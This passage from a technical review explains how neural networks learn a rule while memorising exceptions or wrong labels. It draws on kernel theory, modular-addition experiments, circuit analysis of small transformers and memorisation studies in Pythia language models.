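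for every training label $y_j$, where $\rho_{ij}$ is the similarity of training inputs *i* and *j*. The coefficients depend only on the sum $\mu_\star^2+\lambda$, so the lookup table restrains the linear part exactly as an explicit penalty would. *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) calls this self-induced regularisation, and *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) uses it to explain why kernel methods can fit noisy labels exactly and still generalise.

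The prediction of the linear part of the sum differs from the label by $(\mu_\star^2+\lambda)c_j$. The lookup table makes up $\mu_\star^2c_j$ of that difference, leaving an error of $\lambda c_j$. If $\lambda$ is practically zero and $\mu_\star$ is not zero, the method fits every label, however much data there is.

### The best balance

How much restraint the linear part needs depends on how noisy the labels look to it. A linear function can explain a share $2(1-\varepsilon)^2/\pi$ of the variation in the labels. The rest acts as noise, partly because of the facts and partly because a linear function cannot reproduce a jump from −1 to +1. The ratio of this noise to the explained share is

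$$r=\frac{\pi-2(1-\varepsilon)^2}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}$$

The best value of $(\mu_\star^2+\lambda)/\mu_1^2$ is exactly *r*, so Farné and colleagues' formula for the best penalty comes down to

$$\lambda_{\text{opt}}=r\mu_1^2-\mu_\star^2$$

or zero if that is negative.

If the lookup table supplies exactly the required restraint, λ can be zero. The method then stores every fact and learns the rule as well as kernel ridge regression can. Only the ratio of $\mu_1$ to $\mu_\star$ matters for this, so Farné and colleagues express it as an angle γ, with $\tan\gamma=\mu_1/\mu_\star$. The optimal angle is

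$$\gamma_{\text{opt}}=\arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{r}}$$

It depends on the share of facts but not on the amount of data. It is about 0.92 with no facts and about 0.41 with 50% facts, so the lookup table needs to be stronger relative to the linear part when there are more facts.

With 10% facts, the noise is 0.94 times the explained share and the optimal angle is about 0.80. The table applies the formulas to five kernels at α = 2.22. Two of them correspond to wide networks of random neurons that use ReLU or erf, a smooth S-shaped function.

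| Kernel | Angle γ | Best penalty, λ | Share of the gap filled | Generalisation error | Memorisation error | Generalisation error if all facts are kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0% | 20.8% | 24.4% | cannot keep all |
| Erf | 1.27 | 0.36 | 10% | 20.8% | 16.7% | 22.1% |
| ReLU | 1.03 | 0.14 | 39% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 21.2% |
| Optimal | 0.80 | 0 | 100% | 20.8% | 0% | 20.8% |
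| Strongly non-linear | 0.30 | 0 | 100% | 22.7% | 0% | 22.7% |

The first four kernels learn the rule equally well at their best penalty λ, because λ adds whatever restraint the lookup table doesn't provide. They differ in how many facts they lose at that penalty. The ReLU kernel fills only 39% of the gap but keeps nearly all the facts, since a prediction only needs the right sign to be correct. The erf kernel loses one fact in six. In the last kernel, the lookup table restrains the linear part about eleven times as much as it should, and no positive penalty can undo that.

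By Farné and colleagues' own formulas, storing every fact raises the erf kernel's generalisation error by only 1.3 percentage points in this case, although they conclude that the kernel cannot both learn the rule and memorise the facts well. Using the penalty that is best for the rule harms memorisation far more than storing every fact harms generalisation.

With the hinge loss, the network can no longer learn the rule as well as possible while memorising every fact. At the same α, the best angle for learning the rule is about 0.98, and it requires a positive penalty, which leaves some facts unmemorised. The ReLU kernel then reaches a generalisation error of 20.3%, close to the 20.1% of an ideal learner.

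These results are for the limit of infinite width. Narrower networks with random first layers face a worse trade-off between the rule and the facts, and they can store all the facts only above a certain width. In this model, then, the extra neurons allow a network to keep both.

### Learning the rule more slowly than necessary

As the data grow, the generalisation error of kernel ridge regression approaches

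$$\frac{\sqrt{\pi-2(1-\varepsilon)^2}}{\sqrt2\,\pi(1-\varepsilon)}\;\alpha^{-1/2}$$

With 10% facts, this is about $0.31/\sqrt{\alpha}$, or 3.1% at α = 100. Neither the kernel nor the penalty appears in the formula, so with enough data even a poorly balanced kernel can memorise every fact with almost no loss of accuracy on the rule.

The ideal learner's error falls faster, in proportion to $\alpha^{-1}$, so four times as much data cuts its error to a quarter but only halves the error of kernel ridge regression. The ideal learner is given the process that generates the labels and the share of them that are facts, but not the hidden weights or which labels are random. Its task is also easier, because it only has to learn the rule.

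The hinge loss does not seem to close this gap. A linear model with the hinge loss can match the ideal rate when there are no facts to memorise, but when there are, numerical solutions gave an exponent close to −1/2 for every kernel tested. Farné and colleagues conjecture that this always holds. A loss designed for the purpose could reach the ideal rate, but the resulting model would not store the facts. Whether any network can learn the rule at the ideal rate and also store the facts is an open problem.

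### Networks that learn their own features

Kernels have fixed features, whereas ordinary networks learn theirs. To compare the two, Farné and colleagues built a similar task from CIFAR10 photographs. The rule was to label cats +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were automobiles with random labels. With fixed kernels, the trade-off looked much as it did in the theory. However, two kernels with the same $\mu_1$ and $\mu_\star$ no longer gave the same results, because real images have structure that those two numbers do not capture.

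The main comparison used 6,144 training images, of which 1,228 were automobiles with random labels. The researchers trained a wide two-layer network and a four-layer network, each with about 2.7 million parameters, without regularisation. They then refitted only the last layer of each, with penalties from zero to practically infinite. They measured generalisation on 2,000 new photographs of cats and dogs.

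With the two-layer network's random initial features, the last layer could store all the facts, but at the penalty that gave the best test accuracy, it no longer stored a substantial share of them. Training the features improved both test accuracy and recall at that point, though some of the trade-off remained. In the four-layer network the trade-off disappeared, and the last layer with the best test accuracy still gave the stored label for all 1,228 automobiles.

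The four-layer network seems to have kept at least some of its memorised facts in the layers before the last, which received only 432 features. Before training, a last layer without any penalty could not fit all the random labels from those features. After training it could, so the earlier layers must have arranged the images in a way that reflected those labels.

This agrees with two results on ordinary image classifiers. To save computing time, Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer on different subsets of the data, but this completely failed to detect memorised examples. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper representation. Becker and colleagues found that their extra output layer could predict many random labels from a network's later layers but almost none from its first.

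The image task was easier than the theoretical model's task in one respect. All the facts were pictures of automobiles and all the rule examples were pictures of cats or dogs, so a network could distinguish them by the object shown. In the theoretical model, facts and rule examples look alike. There is also little to distinguish an irregular verb from a regular one until the network has learned it, so the image result is weaker evidence about exceptions of that kind.

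The experiment also doesn't show that depth made the difference. The two networks differed in width and other details, not only in number of layers, and the researchers used a single set of training images with five random starts. When they trained whole networks with different amounts of regularisation, the results pointed the same way, but several runs reached their time limit before the loss had settled.

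The theory cannot fill these gaps because it assumes fixed features, so it cannot explain how training produces features that serve both purposes. The success of a single last layer also does not show that the rule and the facts use separate circuits, since that layer could read both from the same 432 numbers even if the same neurons and weights produced both.

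## Separating the rule from memorised errors in small networks

Modular addition with some wrong training labels is a good test of whether a rule and memorised answers use separate neurons. The rule takes a known form in the weights, a set of waves, and the network can reproduce the wrong labels only by memorising them.

### Sorting neurons by their waves

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To Grok or Not to Grok*, trained a network of 500 squaring neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones. Without regularisation, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy both on the training labels, including the wrong ones, and on unseen questions.

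To measure how closely a neuron's weights follow a single wave, they rewrote each list of 97 weights as a sum of wave components. If $c_k$ is the size of component *k*, the inverse participation ratio (IPR) of the list is

$$\text{IPR}=\frac{\sum_k |c_k|^4}{\left(\sum_k |c_k|^2\right)^2}$$

A list spread evenly over *m* components scores 1/*m*. A pure wave has one or two components, so it scores at least 0.5, while random weights score about 0.02 or 0.03. Every neuron has three lists, one for each number being added and one for the answer, and its score is the average of their scores.

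The neurons fell into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Doshi and colleagues removed them one at a time. When they removed the lowest-scoring neurons first, the network stopped reproducing the wrong labels it had memorised but still answered unseen questions correctly. Starting with the highest-scoring neurons had the opposite effect. Because either ability could be lost while the other remained, the result cannot be explained simply by one kind of question being harder.

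The logits on mislabelled questions also showed that the network was using two solutions. The wrong label and the correct sum both had higher logits than the other answers, as they do for 3 + 3 in the modulo-five example, and the wrong label had the highest.

Squaring neurons produce a term that peaks at the correct sum, but also leftover terms that have to cancel. Without weight decay, the low-scoring neurons helped to cancel these leftover terms as well as memorising. Removing these neurons therefore both helped and harmed the test loss, although it barely affected accuracy.

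### How regularisation removes the wrong labels

With moderate weight decay, the network still reproduced some of the wrong labels but gave the correct sum for the other mislabelled examples. With stronger weight decay, it gave the correct sum for nearly all of them. Its training accuracy then settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct, while its test accuracy was 100%. The network had first fitted all the labels and learned the rule, then dropped the wrong labels. Even stronger weight decay kept shrinking the weights until the network lost the rule as well.

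Dropout had a similar effect because the rule has redundancy that stored answers lack. The rule needs only 48 frequencies, so in a network of 500 neurons, several neurons can share each frequency, and the rule still works when some of them are switched off.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output during training, instead left the low-scoring neurons in place but reduced their output. A network can thus stop giving memorised answers while much of the circuit behind them remains. Moderate weight decay had a similar effect. When Doshi and colleagues removed the high-scoring neurons from a network trained this way, its accuracy on the wrong labels rose. The network had memorised more of these labels than its answers showed, because the rule had been overriding them.

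These networks used squared error. With the usual loss, $-\ln p$, they needed much more regularisation to resist the wrong labels. In *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) used that loss to train a network of 2,000 neurons on addition modulo 113 with 10% of the labels wrong. Without weight decay, the network fitted every label and failed on unseen questions. With a weight decay of 0.0001, it did almost perfectly on both the training labels, including the wrong ones, and unseen questions. With 0.0005, it generalised and stopped fitting the wrong labels. At 0.001, it could not learn the task. In this setting, the network's answers reflected both the rule and the memorised errors only within a narrow range of weight decay.

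### Why wrong labels can come first

Other experiments from 2026 raised the share of wrong labels to as much as 80%, and the two-layer ReLU networks, trained on addition modulo 113, still grokked. At 80%, training on half the table would mean about 1,280 correct labels and 5,100 wrong ones. Test accuracy followed a double-descent curve as width increased, and with suitable settings the larger networks tended to generalise better.

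When every training step used the whole training set, the networks fitted the wrong labels faster than the correct ones. The gap was widest when few labels were wrong. This reverses the usual order, in which networks learn what many examples share before they learn noise.

The researchers explained it by comparing two gradients, $g_c$ from all the correctly labelled examples and $g_n$ from all the wrongly labelled ones. A small training step follows the sum of the two. It lowers the average loss of each group in proportion to

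$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{N_n}$$

where $N_c$ and $N_n$ are the sizes of the groups. At the start of training the two gradients partly opposed each other, but both losses still fell. In the researchers' account, the wrongly labelled group is smaller, so each of its examples can get a larger share of the improvement. Small batches weaken the effect because each batch contains different wrong labels, and a step that helps to store one set does little for the next.

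The researchers reported the same order on MNIST, but those figures don't show memorisation. With 5% of the labels wrong, accuracy after one pass through the data was 10.87% on the wrong labels and 2.86% on the correct ones. A network that had memorised nothing and missed the true digit 97% of the time would still match a randomly chosen wrong digit about one time in nine, or 10.8%. After the second pass, accuracy on the correct labels was 46.29%. The same calculation predicts 6.0% on the wrong labels, and the measured figure was 6.47%.

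Wang and colleagues considered the early fitting of wrong labels unexplained and proposed a different cause. In correct addition, two questions that share one number in the same position never have the same answer. For example, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4 must differ. But a random label can match the label of another such question, and linking the shared number to the shared label then lowers the loss on both. In a complete table, a wrongly labelled question shares a number and a label with about two others on average, whatever the proportion of wrong labels. A correctly labelled question does so with about 2α others, where α is that proportion, which gives 0.2 when 10% of labels are wrong.

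To test this, they took the wrong labels from a second rule whose labels never coincide in this way. Wrong labels can then have partners only among correct labels, and vice versa, so the smaller group has more partners per example. As the theory predicts, the network fitted the wrong labels first when they made up less than half of the data and the correct labels first when they made up more.

An explanation based on group size alone would predict the same result. But when more than half of the labels are random, group size should favour the correct labels, while coincidences should still favour the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on random labels fell faster at almost every noise level, which supports their explanation. Their mathematics assumes small weights and describes only the beginning of training, so it doesn't imply that wrong labels are easier to learn overall.

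### Filtering out everything but one wave

By the end of training under heavy noise, many of the ReLU networks fitted all their labels but did badly on unseen questions. The researchers used a method called frequency filtration to find out whether these networks contained the rule anyway.

For each neuron, they rewrote the output weights as a sum of waves and found the strongest frequency. They kept only that frequency in the output weights and in both lists of input weights, and moved everything else into a remainder. They then tested the network with the filtered weights alone, without further training.

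Each neuron in this task has 3 × 113 = 339 weights. A wave of a given frequency is fixed by its height and phase, so the filter reduces these weights to six numbers and a choice of frequency. The filtered weights are therefore unlikely to encode thousands of unrelated answers.

The network still learned the rule even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, and after filtering it could answer unseen questions almost perfectly. Filtering also worked for modular subtraction and improved networks trained without noise.

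In a transformer, the researchers used a milder filter that kept only the 20 strongest frequencies in the output layer. Accuracy on unseen questions rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The share of wrong labels that the network reproduced fell from 100% to 36.8%, so filtering does not necessarily remove all memorised errors.

Two further checks connected the filtered weights with the known rule. For addition, the filtered neurons' output phases approximately equalled the sum of their input phases, as the rule requires, though less closely when there was more noise. For subtraction, the output phases matched the difference between the input phases, also as required.

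The researchers' other check was to replace the activation function after training, as He and colleagues had done in a network trained without noise. The rule should survive the swap, but there is no reason to expect this of answers that were stored with the help of ReLU's exact shape. The researchers took the result as evidence that the weights in the noisy networks, too, had come close to the exact solution for squaring neurons.

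### Splitting the network by neuron

Frequency filtration works only if someone already knows that the rule consists of waves. The researchers therefore also tried to divide each network into one set of neurons for the rule and another for the wrong labels. They ranked the neurons by IPR or by a score they called neuron strength:

$$S=\max_j|w_j|\;\,\phi\!\left(\max_j|u_j|+\max_j|v_j|\right)$$

Here *u* and *v* are a neuron's input weights, *w* its output weights and φ the activation function. The score is an upper limit on how much the neuron can add to any logit, and it requires no assumption about the rule's form.

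To isolate the rule, they kept the top *k* neurons, choosing the *k* with the best accuracy on a validation set. To isolate the errors, they added neurons from the bottom of the ranking until the selected ones reproduced the wrong labels to a set accuracy. Neuron strength worked about as well as IPR for addition and subtraction, and better for multiplication, where the waves appear only after the numbers are reordered.

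In sufficiently wide networks, the two sets had no neurons in common. Keeping only the neurons selected for the rule improved test accuracy, most clearly when there was little noise, but much less than filtering the whole network did. Filtering the selected neurons helped further but still fell well short of filtering the full network, so despite the lack of overlap, the discarded neurons must have held a useful part of the rule.

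The rule and the memorised errors therefore separate well by frequency but poorly by neuron. A neuron's weights can follow a wave with small irregular deviations, and across hundreds of neurons those deviations can together store memorised answers. Filtering by frequency removes the deviations and keeps the wave, whereas removing the neuron removes both.

Doshi and colleagues had more success with removing neurons, but their problem was easier. Their network already answered unseen questions almost perfectly, so removing neurons only had to get rid of the memorised wrong labels. Under heavy noise, removing neurons also has to recover a rule that hardly shows in the network's answers.

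### Was the rule already there?

The filter's developers concluded that the networks had learned the rule internally, and that the need to fit wrong labels suppressed it in the output. However, the filter itself may have introduced the rule, since its designers knew what to look for.

The phases show why it could not have done so alone. Suppose that a filtered squaring neuron has input phases $\phi_a$ and $\phi_b$ and output phase $\phi_c$. The useful part of its contribution to the logit of answer *j* on the question *x* + *y* is proportional to

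$$\cos\big(\omega(x+y-j)+\delta\big),\qquad \delta=\phi_a+\phi_b-\phi_c$$

In random weights, δ can be any angle, so these contributions cancel over many neurons. If training has brought δ close to zero, they add up. The match can be quite rough, since the combined signal keeps 83% of its full strength even when δ is spread evenly between −60° and 60°. The filter produces clean waves, but the agreement between their phases has to come from training.

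Wang and colleagues' measurements suggest that the rule came from the correctly labelled examples. In their network with 10% noise, the neurons closest to a single wave grew almost entirely because of those examples.

Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, tested the idea more drastically by replacing all the trained weights. The networks had 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the addition table. Swaroop read off each neuron's strongest frequency and its three phases, then built a new network from ideal waves, with square waves for the inputs and cosines for the outputs.

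| Wrong labels | Trained network, unseen questions | Rebuilt network, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.98% | 99.92% |
| 5% | 92.7% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 55.2% | 99.5% |
| 15% | 20.7% | 99.2% |
| 30% | 0.4% | 95.8% |

Swaroop also applied the procedure to random weights and reports that this ruled out the procedure itself as the source of the accuracy. When training accuracy first reached 99%, the trained networks still scored close to zero on unseen questions, but networks rebuilt from their weights at that point already did fairly well. So much of the rule's phase pattern was in the weights before grokking.

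However, rebuilding the network also repaired it by giving every wave the same height, so a neuron whose wave was barely detectable now counts as much as one whose wave was strong. The 95.8% therefore shows how much information about the rule the weights contained, but not how strongly the original network used it.

Frequency filtration keeps the original heights, but it has a related problem. The filtered weights and the remainder add up to the original weights, but the outputs of the two networks do not add up to the original output. For example, suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input of 2 through its filtered weights and 1 through the remainder, and its output weight is 1 in each part. The whole neuron contributes (1 + 1) × (2 + 1) = 6, but the two parts contribute only 2 and 1 when run separately. The missing 3 comes from multiplying each part's input by the other part's output weight.

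A filtered network that answers correctly shows that training had put enough of the rule into the weights for a simple edit to produce a working version. It does not prove that the original network was running the same rule while the rest of the network outweighed it. Removing the remainder also removes these mixed terms, and it can change which ReLU neurons are active.

Removing whole neurons avoids this problem, because the logits are a sum of the neurons' contributions. Doshi and colleagues' results are therefore firmer evidence of two working solutions in one network, but only for networks whose answers already showed the rule.

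In *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) looked for a hidden solution without such a filter, in image classifiers trained on partly random labels. They asked whether this training ruins a network's internal representations, or whether the representations stay useful but the network reads them out badly.

Their method used a probe, a simple classifier that works on the activations of one layer. For each class, they collected the activations of all the training images with that label, including the mislabelled ones, and found the main directions in which those activations varied. The probe then assigned a new image to the class whose directions lay closest to its activations. In almost all the networks, the probe had higher test accuracy than the network itself on at least one layer, and in one case its accuracy was nearly three times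 as high.

*On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) used a simpler probe with one direction per class and copied those directions into the network's final layer. In most cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training. One exception was ResNet-18, the most modern network tested, where probes on the later layers did no better than the network itself.

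A probe can also find structure that training did not create. The original probe scored well above chance even on untrained networks, whose own outputs were no better than chance. With 80% label noise, it did better on the untrained network than on the trained one in three of the combinations of network and dataset. Photographs of the same class resemble one another, and random layers preserve some of that resemblance, so the probe can learn its own classification from the noisy class labels. In addition modulo *p*, questions with the same answer have no such resemblance, so the recovered rule is better evidence of what training left in the weights.

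## How language models store exceptions to a rule

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied small transformers that had learned a rule along with some wrong answers. They concluded that the networks still apply the rule when giving a memorised wrong answer, then override the result. They also concluded that the memorised answers depend on the rule's intermediate steps.

### Two tasks with some wrong answers

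In the first task, the network added two numbers between 1,000 and 4,999. Du and colleagues gave 5% of the 40,000 training sums a random answer that was wrong in every digit. They got similar results with 2% and 10%.

The second task used questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Other sentences in the training data stated that Drew was Adam's mentor and that Drew had a crush on Helen. If the network had not seen this question in training, it had to identify Drew, the bridge entity, and then find Helen. Of the 6,400 training questions, 320 had the wrong person as the answer. A network can memorise a wrong answer without identifying the bridge entity, so the task can show whether it still uses the rule's steps.

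The addition network had four layers, and the relationship network had eight. Du and colleagues trained both from random weights rather than fine-tuning existing models. By the end of training, the networks reproduced almost all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and also answered unseen questions almost perfectly.

The networks learned the rule first. Until about step 5,000, the addition network gave the correct first digit for nearly all the mislabelled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. Then it switched to giving the wrong labels. But in the modular-addition experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), networks often fitted wrong labels faster than correct ones early in training. Du and colleagues don't claim that the rule always comes first, and they cite grokking as a counterexample. The order matters because a network can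 build memorised answers on a rule only if it has at least partly learned that rule.

### The correct answer inside the network

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, a list of numbers called the residual stream, and the network computes its logits from the final total. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier total, which gives the answer the network would produce if it stopped there.

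On the mislabelled sums, the logit lens gave the correct first digit in about 50% of cases one layer before the end, and the memorised digit in about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were nearly 0% and 100%. Du and colleagues also trained a much larger network, with the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, from scratch on this task, and it showed the same two stages.

The thousands digits of the two numbers leave only two candidates for the first digit of the answer, depending on whether the other digits carry a 1. Adding the thousands digits and ignoring the carry would therefore give the right first digit about half the time, so the 50% figure doesn't show that the network completes the correct sum.

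For the relationship questions, the researchers trained a linear probe to read the answer from the activations. At layer 5, the probe found the correct person for more than 30% of the mislabelled questions, compared with 5% for guessing. The test included only about 64 such questions, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

The addition network could also return to the rule partway through an answer. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit of a mislabelled sum, the network almost always completed the answer correctly. The memorised error therefore depended mostly on the first digit, so the researchers focused the rest of their analysis on that digit.

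### Comparing the two circuits

To compare the circuits for unseen and mislabelled questions, Du and colleagues treated the network as a graph, much as Gibson and colleagues did in the Markov-chain task. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward layers, and the edges are the connections between them. One way to test an edge is to swap in its value from a different question, but each edge needs a separate run, and even GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges.

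Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. If an edge carries *z* on the original question and *z′* on the other one, replacing *z* changes the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L\approx(z'-z)\cdot\nabla L$$

where $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the receiving node's input. The researchers used pairs of unseen questions to find the rule's circuit and pairs of mislabelled training questions to find the memory's circuit. They extracted circuits at several levels of faithfulness, defined as

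$$\frac{\ell_{\text{circuit}}-\ell_{\text{other}}}{\ell_{\text{full}}-\ell_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{full}}$ is the answer's logit in the intact network, $\ell_{\text{other}}$ is its logit when the activations come from the other question, and $\ell_{\text{circuit}}$ is its logit when only the circuit keeps its original activations. If $\ell_{\text{full}}$ is 10 and $\ell_{\text{other}}$ is 2, a circuit that gives 9.92 is 99% faithful.

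The two circuits overlapped substantially at every level from 90% to 99%, and the circuit for memory often contained the circuit for the rule. Du and colleagues took this as evidence that the network had extended the rule's circuit to store the exceptions.

Overlap is weak evidence for this, though. The memory's circuit for addition used very many edges, and a circuit with 90% of a network's edges would contain about 90% of any other circuit by chance. The graph's nodes are also coarse, with only 16 attention heads and four feed-forward layers in the addition network, so two calculations that use different neurons in the same layer look identical.

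The extraction method can give an important edge a score near zero, because the gradient can be flat at the original activation even when replacing that activation would change the answer (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). In that paper, averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs produced more faithful circuits on many tasks. Circuits from both versions overlapped heavily with reference circuits, so overlap did not show which version worked better. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) attributes most of the error in such estimates to the non-linear response of later parts of the network.

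Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found that small changes in the data or settings produced very different circuits for the same task. A variant in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives circuits that are at least as stable, and often more stable. But different circuits may do the same job. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used words of different frequency to extract 75 sequence-copying circuits from five language models. The circuits differed in structure, but those extracted with words of one frequency also worked on words of another. Du and colleagues checked that their circuits were faithful, but other equally faithful circuits might overlap less.

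### Disrupting the rule's steps

Interventions give better evidence because they test whether the memorised answers depend on what the rule computes. In the relationship task, the researchers trained a linear probe to identify the bridge entity, then removed from the activations the directions the probe used. They repeated this until a new probe was right less than 10% of the time, then ran the rest of the network on the altered activations.

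This reduced the probability of the correct answer on unseen questions, as expected. It also reduced the probability of memorised wrong answers by a smaller but still substantial amount, especially at layer 2. The controls were removing a random direction and removing the average bridge-entity direction. The network was therefore using Drew to recall a wrong answer that it could have stored without him.

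The bridge entity may just help the network recognise the question. The task has 20 possible bridge entities and 20 second relationships, so knowing both narrows 8,000 questions down to about 20. If that is its role, the network uses an intermediate result of the rule to help look up the memorised answer, and need not start from the rule's final answer and correct it.

In a second set of interventions, Du and colleagues tested whether the network looks up a wrong answer using an exact key, such as all the digits of the sum. If so, hiding any part of the key should make the lookup fail. They disabled important attention heads by forcing each position to attend only to itself. In the relationship task, disabling the heads that read the person or either relationship badly damaged answers to unseen questions but damaged memorised ones less.

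Disabling the heads that read the thousands digits hurt the rule much more than the memory. Disabling the heads that read the hundreds digits hurt the memory about as much as disabling the thousands heads did, but barely affected the rule. This makes sense because the thousands digits form only 16 combinations, so about 125 of the 2,000 mislabelled sums share each one. Adding the hundreds digits gives 1,600 combinations, each shared by only one or two mislabelled sums.

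The researchers concluded that the network spreads a memorised answer over many inputs and intermediate results. The experiments rule out a lookup that needs a complete match, but not one that finds the stored question most similar to the input, because that kind of lookup would also become less accurate gradually as information went missing.

### From a sum to its wrong answer

One of the mislabelled sums was 3536 + 4028, which the network learned to answer with 6108 instead of 7564. Attention heads in the first layer read the thousands digits, 3 and 4, and the hundreds digits, 5 and 0. The rule gives 7 as the first digit, since 3 + 4 = 7 and nothing carries over from the hundreds.

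Later feed-forward neurons respond to ranges of sums, much like neurons in the bag of heuristics in larger language models. One neuron responded strongly to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000, so it should respond to 7,564. At step 1,000, when the network still gave the correct digit, the neuron's activation on this sum was 2.07. In the final network it was only 0.18, although the neuron's response pattern across sums was largely unchanged.

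Such changes can flip an answer. Suppose the logit for the digit 7 was originally 4 higher than the logit for 6, and each neuron of this kind adds half its activation to the logit for 7. The drop from 2.07 to 0.18 then lowers the logit for 7 by about 0.95. Five neurons with the same drop would more than close the gap, so the network would answer 6 and go on to produce the memorised 108.

Du and colleagues call these local changes outlier heuristics. The final network's neurons still followed their old ranges, but with many small irregularities. In the modular-addition networks trained with wrong labels, similar irregularities in the weights stored memorised answers, and frequency filtration removed them.

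To test the idea on whole layers, the researchers ran the final network but replaced a feed-forward layer's activations with those the step-1,000 network produced on the same question. In the later layers, this sharply weakened the memorised answers but had little effect on unseen sums. In the earlier layers, even activations from an unrelated question did only mild damage. The exceptions therefore depended mainly on changes in the later feed-forward layers. But restoring old activations removes the effect of every change to a layer since step 1,000, so this test cannot show that outlier heuristics account for all the memorised answers.

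### Memorised passages in pretraining

Pretraining, a language model's initial training on a huge collection of text, has no clearly marked wrong answers, so researchers instead study passages that a model can repeat word for word. In *Don't Forget!* (2026), Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues examined how these memories develop in six Pythia models, which have between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Pythia's training data and intermediate versions are publicly available.

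A passage counted as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 32 exactly. The researchers called a memorised passage "recited" if it occurred more than five times in the training data and "recollected" otherwise. For each model they took 32 passages of each kind and 64 that it had not memorised.

They then split each change in a passage's loss into parts caused by different influences on training. If an influence moves the weights by −*u*, it changes the loss by

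$$-\lVert\Phi\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\cos(\Phi,u)$$

where Φ is the passage's gradient, averaged over the whole update. The cosine, or alignment, is positive when the influence helps the model learn the passage and negative when it makes the model forget it. The table gives the results for the model with 1 billion parameters.

| Passages | Alignment with training on the passage itself | Alignment with training on other text |
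|---|---|---|
| Recited | 0.3 to 0.4 | Increasingly negative |
| Recollected | About 0.25 | Around zero |
| Not memorised | About 0.18 | Around zero |

Training on other text keeps erasing recited passages, and repetition restores them. Recollected passages survive with few repetitions because other training hardly disturbs them. The model forgot recited passages mainly in its lower layers, where weight decay also weakened them.

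Memorisation began early in training. The loss on recited passages diverged from the loss on the other groups after about 256 of the 143,000 training steps, and the loss on recollected passages did so after about 1,000. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorised passages, almost twice the share in other passages. Its score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time, so the model was already memorising while it was still learning grammar.

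This result doesn't directly contradict *Reason to Rote*, because a passage of ordinary English doesn't break the rules of grammar in the way that a wrong sum breaks the rules of addition. General language skills may even make passages easier to store. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that models absorb new sequences most readily 10–20% of the way through training, although they have more unused capacity before that. The paper suggests that models at that earlier stage may lack the linguistic structure needed to encode the text.

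Eichin and colleagues also stopped the 1-billion-parameter model from reciting the passages by zeroing about one in 50,000 of its weights outside the embeddings (the input representations of tokens). This raised the loss on other text by less than 0.1. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head in the first layer also removed most of the memories, but in the 1-billion-parameter model this raised the loss on other text by about 0.25. One head is unlikely to store so many unrelated passages, so it more likely supplies something the model needs to recall them. The higher loss on other text suggests that the head has general uses too.

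The alignment figures come from simulated updates. The researchers inserted the passages into new batches at saved points in training and had to estimate or leave out parts of the optimiser's state. They also could not reproduce 10–20% of the passages that an earlier study had classed as memorised, probably because of tiny numerical differences.

### Whether larger models memorise faster

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) reported in *Memorization Without Overfitting* that larger language models memorise faster and forget less. They trained models with between 125 million and 13 billion parameters and counted a token as memorised if the model gave it the highest logit. Larger models needed fewer passes through the training text to get 90% of its tokens right. Among models trained to fill in hidden words, smaller ones memorised faster at first on one dataset, but larger ones reached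 high levels of memorisation sooner.

Eichin and colleagues agree that larger models forget less, and found that the influences that erase recited passages are weaker in larger models. They say their results contradict the claim about speed. However, they chose each model's passages separately, from those it had eventually memorised. A larger model's sample may contain passages that a smaller model would never have learned, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. The earlier measure has a different weakness, because it also counts tokens that a model can predict from its general knowledge of English.

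Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided both problems by adding the same invented facts to the pretraining of different Pythia models. The facts described eight made-up entities whose shared properties grouped them into a family tree of categories. Larger models memorised the facts faster, which supports the 2022 claim, this time in the model family that Eichin and colleagues used.

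To test generalisation, the researchers paired one property with only one entity in training, then checked whether the model extended it to that entity's closest relative more than it extended properties from other categories. This preference weakened as model size increased, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters in Pythia and from 1 billion to 7 billion in OLMo 2. The trend was clearest between the smallest and largest models. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that larger models store the facts before learning the categories becomes necessary, which resembles the race between memorising and learning a rule in Song and Ye's networks. Models that had already trained for longer on other text, however, generalised more strongly.

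How fast a model memorises is also different from how much it has memorised when training stops. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents containing personal details and found that model size had no consistent effect on memorisation at the point where validation loss was lowest. Memorisation kept rising after that, until training had lasted roughly ten times as long.

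### When memorising damages the rule

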